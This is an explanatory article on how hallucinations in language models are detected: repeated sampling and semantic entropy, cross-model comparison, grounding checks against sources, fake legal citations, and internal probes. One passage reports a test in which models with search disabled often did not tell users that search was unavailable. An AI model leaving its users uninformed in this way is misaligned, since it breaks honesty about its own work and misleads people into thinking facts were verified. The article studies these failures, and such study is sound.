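The main objection to all these methods is that a model can repeat an error as consistently as a fact. If it has learned a misconception, all ten answers may agree, which would make the semantic entropy zero.

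Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and 8 of its 20 errors are systematic, meaning it gives the same wrong answer every time. A system that flags every question whose answers vary will miss those 8. If 72 of the right answers are unanimous, then 8 of the 80 unanimous answers are wrong. Keeping only unanimous answers halves the error rate from 20% to 10%, but more samples will not reduce it further.

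Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit and argue that systematic errors have different causes and need different remedies. They note that semantic entropy outperformed a trained classifier that could in principle detect both kinds of error, which suggests that confabulations were a large share of the total. But their main tests used models from 2023. Tan and colleagues found that larger models make far fewer varying errors but at least as many systematic ones, which implies that repeated sampling will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

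Estimates of the share of hallucinations that a model repeats consistently differ widely. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) asked Llama 3 8B questions from SQuAD, a Wikipedia-based question set. For about 12% of its hallucinations, the model gave identical answers in all ten runs. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested four models on seven sets of questions and tasks. Among the questions that produced hallucinations, the share whose answers all fell into one group ranged from 39% on deliberately ambiguous questions to 99% on summaries of financial texts.

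The 99% probably overstates how often the models repeated themselves exactly. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by a numerical measure of similarity, which can put two summaries in the same group even if they differ in an important figure. With GPT-5.4, semantic entropy was no better than chance on these summaries (AUROC 0.49). A measure that used the degree of similarity between answers instead of grouping them reached 0.75, so the summaries must have differed in ways that the grouping ignored.

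Post-training can make the problem worse by narrowing the range of answers. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) drew ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. In a comparison on 200 of the questions, the post-trained version of Qwen3-14B gave ten answers in one group on 28.5% of them, and the version without post-training did so on 1.0%.

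In another model family, the rate was zero after pretraining, 1.5% after training on example answers and 4.0% after training on preferences between answers. A third family, Tulu 3, reached only 0.5% after the full training process, so the effect depends heavily on how the model is trained.

These rates do not measure undetected errors, because correct answers should also form a single group. Liu also grouped answers by shared pairs of letters rather than by entailment, so some of the difference between the two versions of Qwen may arise because the post-trained version words its answers more uniformly.

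The content of the training data can have a similar effect. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning on a narrower range of examples made models write less varied simple stories. An alternative training method substantially reduced this loss of variety.

Li and colleagues tried to restore variety by training models on several wordings of each right answer. They expected a model's answers to then vary in wording on questions it could answer correctly, and in meaning on questions it could not. On TriviaQA, the best version raised the AUROC of semantic entropy for Llama 3 8B from 0.78 to 0.82, while ordinary fine-tuning had no effect. On real search queries, the AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.75, but ordinary fine-tuning raised it almost as much. The approach seems to help, although not all of the gain comes from the added variety.

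### Adding the probabilities of words

Even when ten answers agree, the probabilities of the individual words may indicate some uncertainty. If a model gives a wrong name a probability of 0.9, there is a 35% chance that the name will appear in all ten answers. Semantic entropy based on counts would then be zero, but 0.9 may still be lower than the model's usual probability for a fact it reliably gets right.

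Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY therefore combined the two signals. Their simplest score averages the model's uncertainty about each next word and adds a measure of how much its confidence differs between the ten answers, without considering what the answers mean. With GPT-5.4, this score had an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.81 on the seven sets, compared with 0.48 to 0.62 for semantic entropy. They also trained classifiers on both signals, and these gave the best result in nearly half of all comparisons. No method was best in every comparison, and with at most 200 examples per set, many of the differences could be due to chance.

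Some errors pass both checks. Depending on the set, between 21% and 56% of the hallucinations whose sampled answers all fell into one group also had less word-level uncertainty than a typical right answer, so the model's output gave little sign that they were wrong.

The probabilities themselves can also be unreliable. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) estimate how sensitive each answer's probability is to small disturbances and adjust the unstable ones before computing the entropy. This improved detection in 116 experiments, all on models with 13 billion parameters or fewer.

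### Comparing different models

Comparing answers from different models can reveal errors that repeated answers from one model do not. The three chatbots that explained PGGB gave three incompatible meanings. Even if each had repeated its answer ten times, comparing them would have shown that at least two were wrong or that the abbreviation was ambiguous. Tan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1-70B rarely shared a systematic error, which suggests that such comparisons could often help.

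*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) measures uncertainty as the sum of two quantities. The first is the variation among a model's own answers, and the second is how much further those answers are from other models' answers than from each other. Suppose a model's answers are identical, but their average similarity to the other models' answers is only 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The variation within the model is 0, the disagreement with the others is 0.8, and the total is 0.8.

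They tested this on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To keep the number of samples equal, they compared two answers from each of the five models with ten answers from one. On HotpotQA, where each question requires several facts, the total score raised the average AUROC by 0.15. Even among the 5% of answers with the least variation within a model, where repeated sampling is weakest, the wrong answers differed more from the other models' answers than the right ones did.

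The gains on SimpleQA were smaller. The AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still close to chance.

Comparing models works best when a question has one right answer and many possible wrong ones. It worked poorly for summaries, since models can write different but equally good ones. It also causes false alarms when only one model answers correctly, because its answer differs from the others'. And if the models learned the same misconception from similar training data, they will give the same wrong answer.

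A second model can help detect errors without generating its own answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) feeds the first model's answer to a second model and measures how low a probability the second model assigns to the words. Low probability suggests an error, and the system can then pass the question to a stronger model.

### Inconsistent answers from consumer chatbots

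Most of these experiments used short test questions and direct access to a model. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026 by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, examines the chatbots that the public uses. Full Fact's staff put the same questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The report covers 22 questions, from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and asylum support. One of its five criteria was consistency, which means giving materially the same answer over time and when the question is reworded.

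Many of the answers were accurate and reliable, but in a handful of cases a chatbot gave clearly inconsistent answers, and one abandoned a coherent answer. A person who asks only once can't notice the inconsistency. The study does not show that these chatbots were guessing, because an answer can also change from day to day after a software update or a new search result.

Full Fact also found errors that repeated questions might not expose. Some chatbots presented outdated information as current. On topics where the rules differ between the UK's four nations, several gave the rules for one part as if they applied everywhere. Comparing chatbots could also miss this mistake, because more than one made it.

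### The cost of extra answers

Computing semantic entropy from ten answers requires generating about ten times as much text as a single answer. Grouping the answers by meaning adds at most 45 comparisons, each in two directions, and far fewer when most answers agree. Kuhn and colleagues used a small model for this step, so it added little computation. A system can generate the ten answers at the same time, which limits the delay for the user but does not reduce the total computation.

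Checking long answers takes more computation. SelfCheckGPT's most accurate version generates 20 extra passages and, for a typical passage of eight sentences, makes 160 separate judgments. The biographies in Farquhar and colleagues' test contained about seven claims each. With two questions per claim and three answers per question, checking one biography would take about 42 additional answers, plus the work of extracting the claims and writing the questions.

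Developers can save money by drawing fewer answers, as in the double check on SimpleQA, or by training a probe to estimate semantic entropy from a single run. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, use only the word probabilities from one answer. Their score combines the average and highest uncertainty about the next word, each compared with the usual range for correct answers. Across ten models and eight sets of questions, they found no statistically significant difference between this score and methods that need five or more answers. The score requires word probabilities, which not every provider offers, whereas anyone can ask a chatbot the same question again.

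## Detecting errors by checking claims against sources

Repeated sampling misses systematic errors, but comparing an answer with an outside source can expose them. If a chatbot repeatedly expands PGGB as "Perfect Guard Group Buy", someone who looks up the acronym will find the paper that introduced PanGenome Graph Builder. A grounding check automates this comparison by testing whether a source supports each claim in an answer.

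### From an answer to a verdict

Suppose a chatbot writes a short biography of a fictional chemist: "Ilse Maran was born in Tartu in 1931. She trained as a chemist and joined the Porcelain Institute in 1958, where she invented a lead-free glaze." The only source is an obituary: "Born in Tartu in 1931, Maran took a degree in chemistry and joined the Porcelain Institute in 1962. Her students remember her patience."

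A language model first splits the biography into claims that can be true or false separately. It then rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own. "Where she invented a lead-free glaze" becomes "Ilse Maran invented a lead-free glaze at the Porcelain Institute", because the original wording has no name to search for. For each claim, the system finds the passage most likely to settle it. A judge, which can be another language model or a small trained classifier, then decides whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.

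| Claim | What the obituary states | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ilse Maran was born in Tartu | Born in Tartu | Supported |
| Ilse Maran was born in 1931 | Born in 1931 | Supported |
| Ilse Maran trained as a chemist | Took a degree in chemistry | Supported |
| Ilse Maran joined the Porcelain Institute in 1958 | Joined in 1962 | Contradicted |
| Ilse Maran invented a lead-free glaze at the Porcelain Institute | Nothing | Unsupported |

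The judge tests for entailment, as in the grouping step of semantic entropy, but only in one direction. The passage must entail the claim, but the claim may be vaguer than the passage. For example, the obituary would support "Maran had joined the institute by 1970", even though that claim doesn't specify that she joined in 1962.

Finally, the system combines the verdicts. Three of the five claims have support, so the biography scores 60%. Under a stricter rule, the whole biography fails because at least one claim lacks support. For a user who wants to correct the text, the separate verdicts are more useful than either overall result.

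The score also depends on how finely the model splits the text. If it keeps "born in Tartu in 1931" as one claim, two of four claims have support and the score drops to 50%, although the biography is the same. Splitting can also change the meaning. If the chatbot had written that Maran "may have invented" the glaze, the model could drop "may have" when splitting the text, which could cause a cautious sentence to be marked as false. And if two chemists share the name Ilse Maran, a biography that mixes their lives could pass every check, because each claim is true of one of them.

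### A supplied document or the open web

The right response to the claim about the glaze depends on what the user asked for. If the user supplied the obituary and asked for a summary, the claim is a hallucination even if Maran did invent the glaze. The system needs to read only the obituary to check it.

If the user only asked who Maran was, the glaze's absence from the obituary proves little. The system should keep searching, and might find a museum catalogue that credits Maran with the glaze. An open-web check has to distinguish "false" from "not found", and someone has to decide when to stop searching. The check also has to handle sources that disagree. If the institute's own staff list gives 1958, the biography may be right and the obituary wrong.

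FActScore, introduced by Min, Krishna and colleagues in 2023, was one of the early systems that set the pattern for this work. It split biographies written by language models into short claims and reported the share that Wikipedia supported, which was 58% for the ChatGPT of the time. Using only Wikipedia made the check simple and repeatable, but a true claim that Wikipedia omitted lowered the model's score.

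SAFE, which Wei, Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, checked claims against Google search results instead of Wikipedia. For each claim, a language model wrote several queries in turn, read the results and gave a verdict. On about 16,000 claims that people had already labeled for FActScore, SAFE agreed with the human labels 72% of the time. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76. If that ratio holds for all the disagreements, SAFE was wrong on at least about 7% of the claims, since some of the verdicts it shared with the human labelers may also have been wrong.

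If an answer is scored only by the share of its claims that sources support, it can score well by saying very little. "Ilse Maran was born in Tartu" would score 100% if that one claim were supported. The SAFE paper therefore combines this share with a second measure, which compares the number of supported claims with the number a user might want.

### Results on supplied documents

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding test, from December 2024, handles short answers differently. Each of its 1,719 tasks gives the model a document of up to about 20,000 words and a request that can be answered from it. Judge models first reject replies that don't fulfill the request, then check whether the document supports every claim in the remaining replies. The test averages the verdicts of three judges from different companies, since a model may favor replies from its own family.

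A year later, DeepMind included a revised version in a set of four tests. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score, 68.8%, with 69.0% on supplied documents and 83.8% on questions it could research with a search engine. These scores predate the GPT-6 models. A reply fails a task if it contains one unsupported claim or is unhelpful, so the document score doesn't mean that 31% of Gemini's claims about documents were false.

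Vectara, a company that sells search software to businesses, runs a leaderboard in which each model summarizes a set of documents and a small classifier checks every summary against its source document. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that contain something the source does not support. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* gives the rates at GPT-5's launch in 2025 as 1.4% for GPT-5, 1.49% for GPT-4o and 0.795% for the older o3-mini at its high reasoning setting.

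A hallucination rate means little without a description of the documents being summarized. Those earlier rates were low enough to make summarization look nearly solved, but when Vectara moved to a larger set of longer and more varied documents in November 2025, several leading reasoning models had rates above 10%. Most of that increase must come from the documents, because the models had not become several times worse in a few months. A law firm that summarizes long contracts should therefore not expect the rate that a model achieved on short news articles.

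### How OpenAI measures factual errors

OpenAI uses a grading model with web access to look for factual errors in its chatbots' responses. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes tests on three sets of difficult prompts: a set representing ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing errors, and hard medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI reports both the percentage of claims with an error and the percentage of responses with at least one.

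GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced, on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cut errors by over 60% on the high-stakes prompts but by only about 30% on the other two sets. OpenAI chose prompts on which models are likely to hallucinate, so the results don't measure how often ordinary users encounter errors. They also give only relative reductions, and a hospital would need to know whether a 60% reduction meant a fall from 10% to 4% or from 1% to 0.4%.

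The percentage of claims that are wrong and the percentage of responses that contain an error can differ widely for the same model. According to Aigazine, OpenAI's figures for the earlier GPT-5.2 Thinking were 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses. If errors were scattered at random, responses of about seven claims would produce that gap. A developer could lower the percentage of faulty responses by making responses shorter, which is a good reason to report both figures.

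Comparing models on conversations that users flagged is slightly unfair. If two models are equally accurate but make different mistakes, a set of conversations collected because one of them failed will make the other look better. This could exaggerate Sol's improvement on the flagged set, but it can't explain a similar improvement on the factual conversations, which OpenAI did not select from users' complaints.

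How the conversations were selected matters more for the next generation, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers only conversations in which users had reported an error. OpenAI counted the responses with any factual error and measured how often a model repeated the reported one. GPT-6 Astra made "substantially fewer" factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the reported ones, especially at the fastest settings. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna improved on their predecessors in the same way. If some of the complaints were about GPT-5.6 Sol's own answers, part of Astra's lead comes from using conversations that were selected for GPT-5.6 Sol's errors.

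In a related test from the same system card, OpenAI gave models tasks that would normally require a web search, disabled the search tool, and recorded how often the final message failed to mention that search was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this about ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. A user who isn't told may assume that the model looked the facts up when it relied on memory.

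### Supported claims that are false

A grounding check measures whether a claim agrees with a source, so a false claim can pass if the source is wrong. Outdated pages are a common cause. If a model gives the Bank of Canada's policy rate as 4.25% and the search returns a page from before the rate changed, the claim will pass and the outdated rate will look verified. Systems can reduce this risk by preferring recent pages for facts that change, but they have to identify those facts first.

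Other sources were wrong from the start. The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026) describes two audits of Perplexity, a search engine that answers questions in prose with footnotes. In one, Trellner Research found three linked websites with 215,128 machine-made pages recommending software. These sites had become the third-largest source of evidence for Perplexity's product recommendations. A recommendation taken from one of these pages would pass a grounding check, and finding it on all three sites would not be independent confirmation, because they belong to one network.

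Checking the citations themselves is a separate task. A citation is accurate if the page exists and supports the sentence that cites it. In the other audit, Haus Research examined 1,826 of Perplexity's citations for facts about 210 technology companies. It found that 34.7% led to pages that would not open or that contained none of the cited figures. For questions about who runs a company, only 44.3% of citations passed. Readers would notice these failures only if they opened the links. Some citations that failed may belong to true statements whose links are broken. A citation that passed may still not support its claim, because the page may give the right number for a different year or product.

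Invented references can spread from a model's answer into published papers, where they look like independent evidence that the cited work exists. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were hallucinated. Preprint servers and journals caught only a fraction of them.

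The opposite mistake is to reject a true claim because the system found no source for it. The evidence may be behind a paywall, in another language or only on paper. This affects obscure subjects most, so a system that deletes every unsupported claim will leave little in a biography of someone like Maran. "I found no source for this" is more accurate than "this is false", and the user can see that the claim still needs checking.

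Even with good sources, the judge makes mistakes. Suppose 20 of a model's 1,000 claims are wrong, and the judge catches 90% of wrong claims but also flags 5% of right ones. It will flag 18 wrong claims and 49 right ones. Almost three quarters of its warnings are then false alarms, and the measured error rate is 6.7% instead of 2%.

Such false alarms also hide progress. If a new model makes 60% fewer errors, 8 of its 1,000 claims are wrong. The same judge will flag about 7 of those and 50 correct claims, so the measured error rate will fall from 6.7% to 5.7%, an apparent improvement of 15%. OpenAI's grader measured an improvement of about 60%, which suggests that false alarms made up a small part of its count, if it treated both models' answers alike. The comparison can't reveal errors that the grader missed in both models, for instance because it makes the same factual mistakes.

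### Fabricated court citations

Courts provide the best-documented cases of invented sources, because opposing lawyers and judges look up the precedents in a filing. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case against an airline, lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that ChatGPT had generated those copies too, so the lawyers were supporting the model's claims with sources from the same model. In June 2023, the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

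Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of legal cases involving AI hallucinations. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. Eleven months earlier it contained about 712, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

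An entry is a decision in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, though in a few entries AI use was only alleged. The court did not necessarily punish that person. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October 2026, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

New cases seem to have become less frequent during 2026. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He largely credits better models and tools for the decline. He also does not think there are that many cases, all things considered.

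The decline may be smaller than it looks. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026 if Charlotin sorts them by date of decision. But the database held only about 712 at the end of December 2025, so he must have added more than 200 older decisions since then. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way. The database also can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many fake citations went unnoticed.

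An experiment can measure the rate of hallucinated citations directly. In Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, researchers gave about 100 legal drafting requests to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT and looked up the more than 8,000 citations in the responses. The early GPT-4o models invented far fewer citations than the GPT-3.5 models, but the rate rose again with GPT-5.1, which hallucinated 6.57% of its citations. At that rate, a brief with 20 citations would have about a 74% chance of containing at least one fake if the errors were independent. Newer models also cited more cases, including less familiar ones that take longer to verify. GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, so this result doesn't rule out Charlotin's explanation for the decline in 2026.

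Fake cases are the easiest legal errors to detect because the system only has to check whether the case exists. The Free Law Project, an American nonprofit, offers a free service that compares citations with more than 18 million in its database and flags any it can't find. A flagged citation may be to a real case that the database lacks, so a person should look further before accusing anyone of inventing it.

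The service does not check whether a case supports the argument. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, explains that this requires reading the decision carefully. Charlotin recorded a filing to a British tribunal that contained one fabricated case and four misrepresented ones. A lookup could have caught only the fabricated case. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a filing in which every case was real but the quotations did not exist. After learning this, the lawyer removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases.

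A decision can also be real and support the argument but no longer be the law, because a later court overturned it. Commercial databases called citators track this, and the Free Law Project is building a free one. Hicks cites tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. This error is like the outdated policy rate, but it is harder to notice because a decision's text doesn't change when it is overturned.

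Giving the model access to a legal database reduces invention but does not ensure correct answers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Magesh and colleagues (2025) in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Vaquill examined American lawyers' cases and found 117 entries that named the tool. In roughly 30 to 40 of those, it was a product sold to lawyers.

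Ordinary web searches carry a similar risk, because many search engines now show an AI-written answer alongside the links. A British crown prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent in a High Court dispute. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes The Guardian, which traced the citation to an AI response generated during an internet search. That response was another model's claim and needed checking like any other.

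## Detecting errors from signals inside the model

Other detectors use numbers that the model already computes while writing a single answer, so they don't need a source to check against or repeated sampling. The premise is that these numbers carry information about whether the model knows the answer, even when its text shows no doubt. For example, a chatbot can state an invented meaning of PGGB as firmly as the real one, but inventing a meaning may involve a different computation from recalling it.

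### Word probabilities

The simplest signals are the probabilities the model assigns to the words in its answer. A low probability may only mean that the model could have given the same answer in other words, which is why semantic entropy groups answers by meaning. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which are both correct answers to the same question. A detector that uses only probability will treat the less likely wording as more doubtful.

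Length causes a similar problem. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, so 20 words at 0.95 each give 0.36, while three words at 0.8 each give 0.51. The longer answer looks more doubtful even though the model gave each of its words a higher probability. Averaging over the words corrects this, but it can hide one invented date in an otherwise predictable sentence.

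The score from Villani and colleagues therefore also uses the point of highest uncertainty in the answer. Its AUROC for GPT-4o mini ranged from 0.62 to 0.74 on eight sets of questions. These figures may be slightly too high, because Villani and colleagues used the same answers to set the normal range and to test the score. The score works poorly on answers of fewer than about ten words, and it can't detect an error that the model considers highly probable, for instance because its training data was wrong.

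Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording, since the model only has to choose a letter. In this format, the largest model Kadavath and colleagues tested was well calibrated on a wide range of subjects. But when they replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration became much worse. So good calibration among given options doesn't mean the model can detect when all of them are wrong, and chatbot users rarely supply options.

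### Asking the model to judge its own answer

Kadavath and colleagues also had models evaluate their own answers. After a model answered a question, they showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They took the probability the model assigned to "(A)" as the probability that the answer was true, or P(True). Because the model chooses between only two letters, this probability isn't split among different wordings of the same answer.

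Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. It improved when the prompt included 20 examples, and for short answers it improved again when the prompt also included five of the model's own sampled answers. For instance, if the model is judging whether "James Monroe" was the third US president, "Thomas Jefferson" might appear twice among the samples. Generating these samples takes extra compute. Models of every size were also better at judging answers from smaller models than at judging their own. One likely reason is that the same gap in knowledge can lead a model to give a wrong answer and then to judge it correct.

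A model can also estimate how likely it is to be right before it answers. For each trivia question, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers from the model. If 20 were right, they labeled the question "known" 20 times and "unknown" 10 times in the training data. After training on these labels, the largest model predicted its own success on new trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.86. It also predicted a higher chance of success when the prompt included a document that addressed the question.

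These labels can overstate knowledge when a question has many right answers. If asked for a composite (non-prime) number, a model that picks numbers between 1 and 100 at random will be right about three quarters of the time, so it would be labeled as knowing the answer. The model may also have learned which questions are hard in general, not which facts it lacks. To check this, the researchers compared two equally capable models trained on different text. Each predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's, so general difficulty was not the whole explanation.

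*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model's answer contains useful information that the question does not. The study had small open models decide whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger system, and scored the decisions by macro F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and gives both choices equal weight. On mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B, methods that used only the question and no extra training scored at most 0.57. The lowest word probability in a single answer scored 0.76, about the same as semantic entropy from five answers (0.75).

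### How to train a probe

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For each word, every layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations or the hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that uses these activations to predict something, such as whether an answer is wrong.

To train a probe, a developer collects answers from the model, labels each one right or wrong, and records the activations at a chosen layer and word, often the last word of the answer. An algorithm then finds a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for wrong answers and low for right ones:

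probability of error = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose h has two activations, with weights of 2 and −1, and b is −0.5. An answer with activations of 1.2 and 0.4 has a sum of 1.5, which σ converts to 0.82. An answer with activations of 0.1 and 0.9 has a sum of −1.2, which becomes 0.23. The developer chooses a cut-off using answers that were not in the probe's training data. A cut-off of 0.5 would flag the first answer and accept the second. The probe adds almost no computation, because the model has already produced the activations.

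What a probe learns depends on which examples the developer contrasts. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern of activations that indicates a right answer. They subtracted the activations for a question with no answer from those for the same question with its right answer. Using the resulting pattern to choose among the options in science questions, they got the right answer only 27.6% of the time for the small model Gemma 2 2B, about as often as by guessing at random. The pattern mostly reflected whether any answer was present, right or wrong. When they instead subtracted the activations for wrong answers from those for right answers, accuracy rose to 66.5%.

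Probes can also be trained without an answer key. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues introduced semantic entropy probes, which use the model's activations to estimate how much its answers would vary in meaning if it were asked the same question repeatedly. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports that these probes come close to the accuracy of repeated sampling but don't match it. Like repeated sampling, they also miss systematic errors.

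### Flagging invented names as the model writes

Obeso and colleagues trained probes that score every word as the model writes it, so a system can flag an invented name, date or citation before the answer is complete. They had open models write long, detailed answers about subjects such as famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date and citation and labeled it as supported or hallucinated, counting items with insufficient evidence as hallucinated. As training progressed, it gave more weight to the most suspicious word in each item, because in a phrase like "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong.

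The detector has two versions. One, a linear probe, leaves the language model unchanged. The other also trains a small set of added weights inside the model, which improves detection but can change what the model writes. A penalty on such changes kept them close to zero with little loss of accuracy. The table gives the AUROC of both versions on Llama 3.3 70B. Word entropy is the model's uncertainty about each next word.

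| Test | Word entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with added weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes did well on the medical and mathematical sets, though they were trained on neither. But a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 still makes many mistakes. In long factual answers, the best probe detected 72% of the hallucinated items when its cut-off was set to flag 10% of the correct ones. If an answer contained 100 names and dates, 20 of them invented, it would detect about 14 of the invented ones and wrongly flag 8 of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for practical use.

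The labels are imperfect too. Claude agreed with a human checker on 84% of 50 items. In passages with planted errors, it found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. The same procedure labeled both the training answers and the long test answers. Part of the probes' lead over semantic entropy, which is not trained on labels, may therefore come from the probes learning patterns in Claude's labeling.

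The probes also target invented items rather than false connections between real ones, such as the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago.

### Familiar names and the "can't answer" circuit

Some of these signals distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched Google's Gemma 2 models for features, patterns of activation that correspond to a recognizable concept. They classified a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They then looked for features active for only one group. One feature was active for "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

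These features influence whether the model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names and strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined almost every question. Strengthening the known-name feature slightly reduced refusals. In one example, it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the two larger models they tested. They found the features in the model before post-training, and the same features affected refusals in the finished chatbot, which suggests that post-training used an existing mechanism.

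Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, "can't answer" features push the model to say it has too little information. A question about Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which suppress this default, so the model answers. The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin does not activate them, so the model declines. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features artificially, Claude replied that Batkin plays chess.

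The circuit can produce a hallucination when the model recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not co-write. His name had activated the known-entity features, though more weakly than Michael Jordan's did. These features suppressed the refusal, so the model gave a plausible title instead. When the researchers suppressed the features, Claude declined to answer.

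This explanation is incomplete. Anthropic notes that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. Activating the unknown-name features also did not make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan, so other parts of the model must contribute to the decision.

### Truth, familiarity or difficulty

If a familiar name can trigger a wrong answer, a probe may be detecting whether the name is familiar rather than whether the answer is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on about 12,300 factual prompts. It distinguished between errors based on a strong association with the subject and errors that had little to do with the subject. For example, a model may give Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago instead of Honolulu because he is closely associated with Chicago. For an obscure person, it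 may name a likely city.

To classify each error, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. They counted an error as associated with the subject if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers. They then trained probes to distinguish each type of error from correct answers. The table gives the probes' AUROC for Llama 3 8B.

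| Signal | Errors from association | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on three kinds of internal signal | 0.58–0.69 | 0.91–0.93 |
| Word probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |

The probes detected guesses about unfamiliar subjects well but had much more trouble with errors from association. Results on a second model, Mistral 7B, were similar. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. A score of 0.69 is still better than chance, so some information about truth may remain. The classification itself makes associated errors resemble right answers in their dependence on the subject's name, but the two also looked alike when the researchers disturbed other parts of the computation.

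Errors from association are more common for well-known subjects. They made up about 1% of errors on the least popular subjects and 29% on the most popular, based on shares reported by Cheang and colleagues. Repeated-sampling methods also had trouble detecting these errors, so combining sampling with a probe may not help much. A source that gives Obama's birthplace would expose the error.

A probe can also score well by recognizing hard questions. Suppose a test has 50 questions about capitals, of which the model answers 90% correctly, and 50 about obscure birthdays, of which it answers 10% correctly. A probe that detects only the topic, and rates every birthday answer as doubtful, would have an AUROC of 0.90 even though it could not distinguish a correct birthday from a wrong one.

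Several studies from 2026 therefore measured how much activations add to simpler information. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe predicted correctness at most about three percentage points better than prompt features such as category, a difference within the experiment's noise. On obscure subjects, it did 2.5 points worse. The paper argues that a model must represent its decision to refuse because it makes that decision itself, but need not represent whether an answer is correct, since that depends on the outside world.

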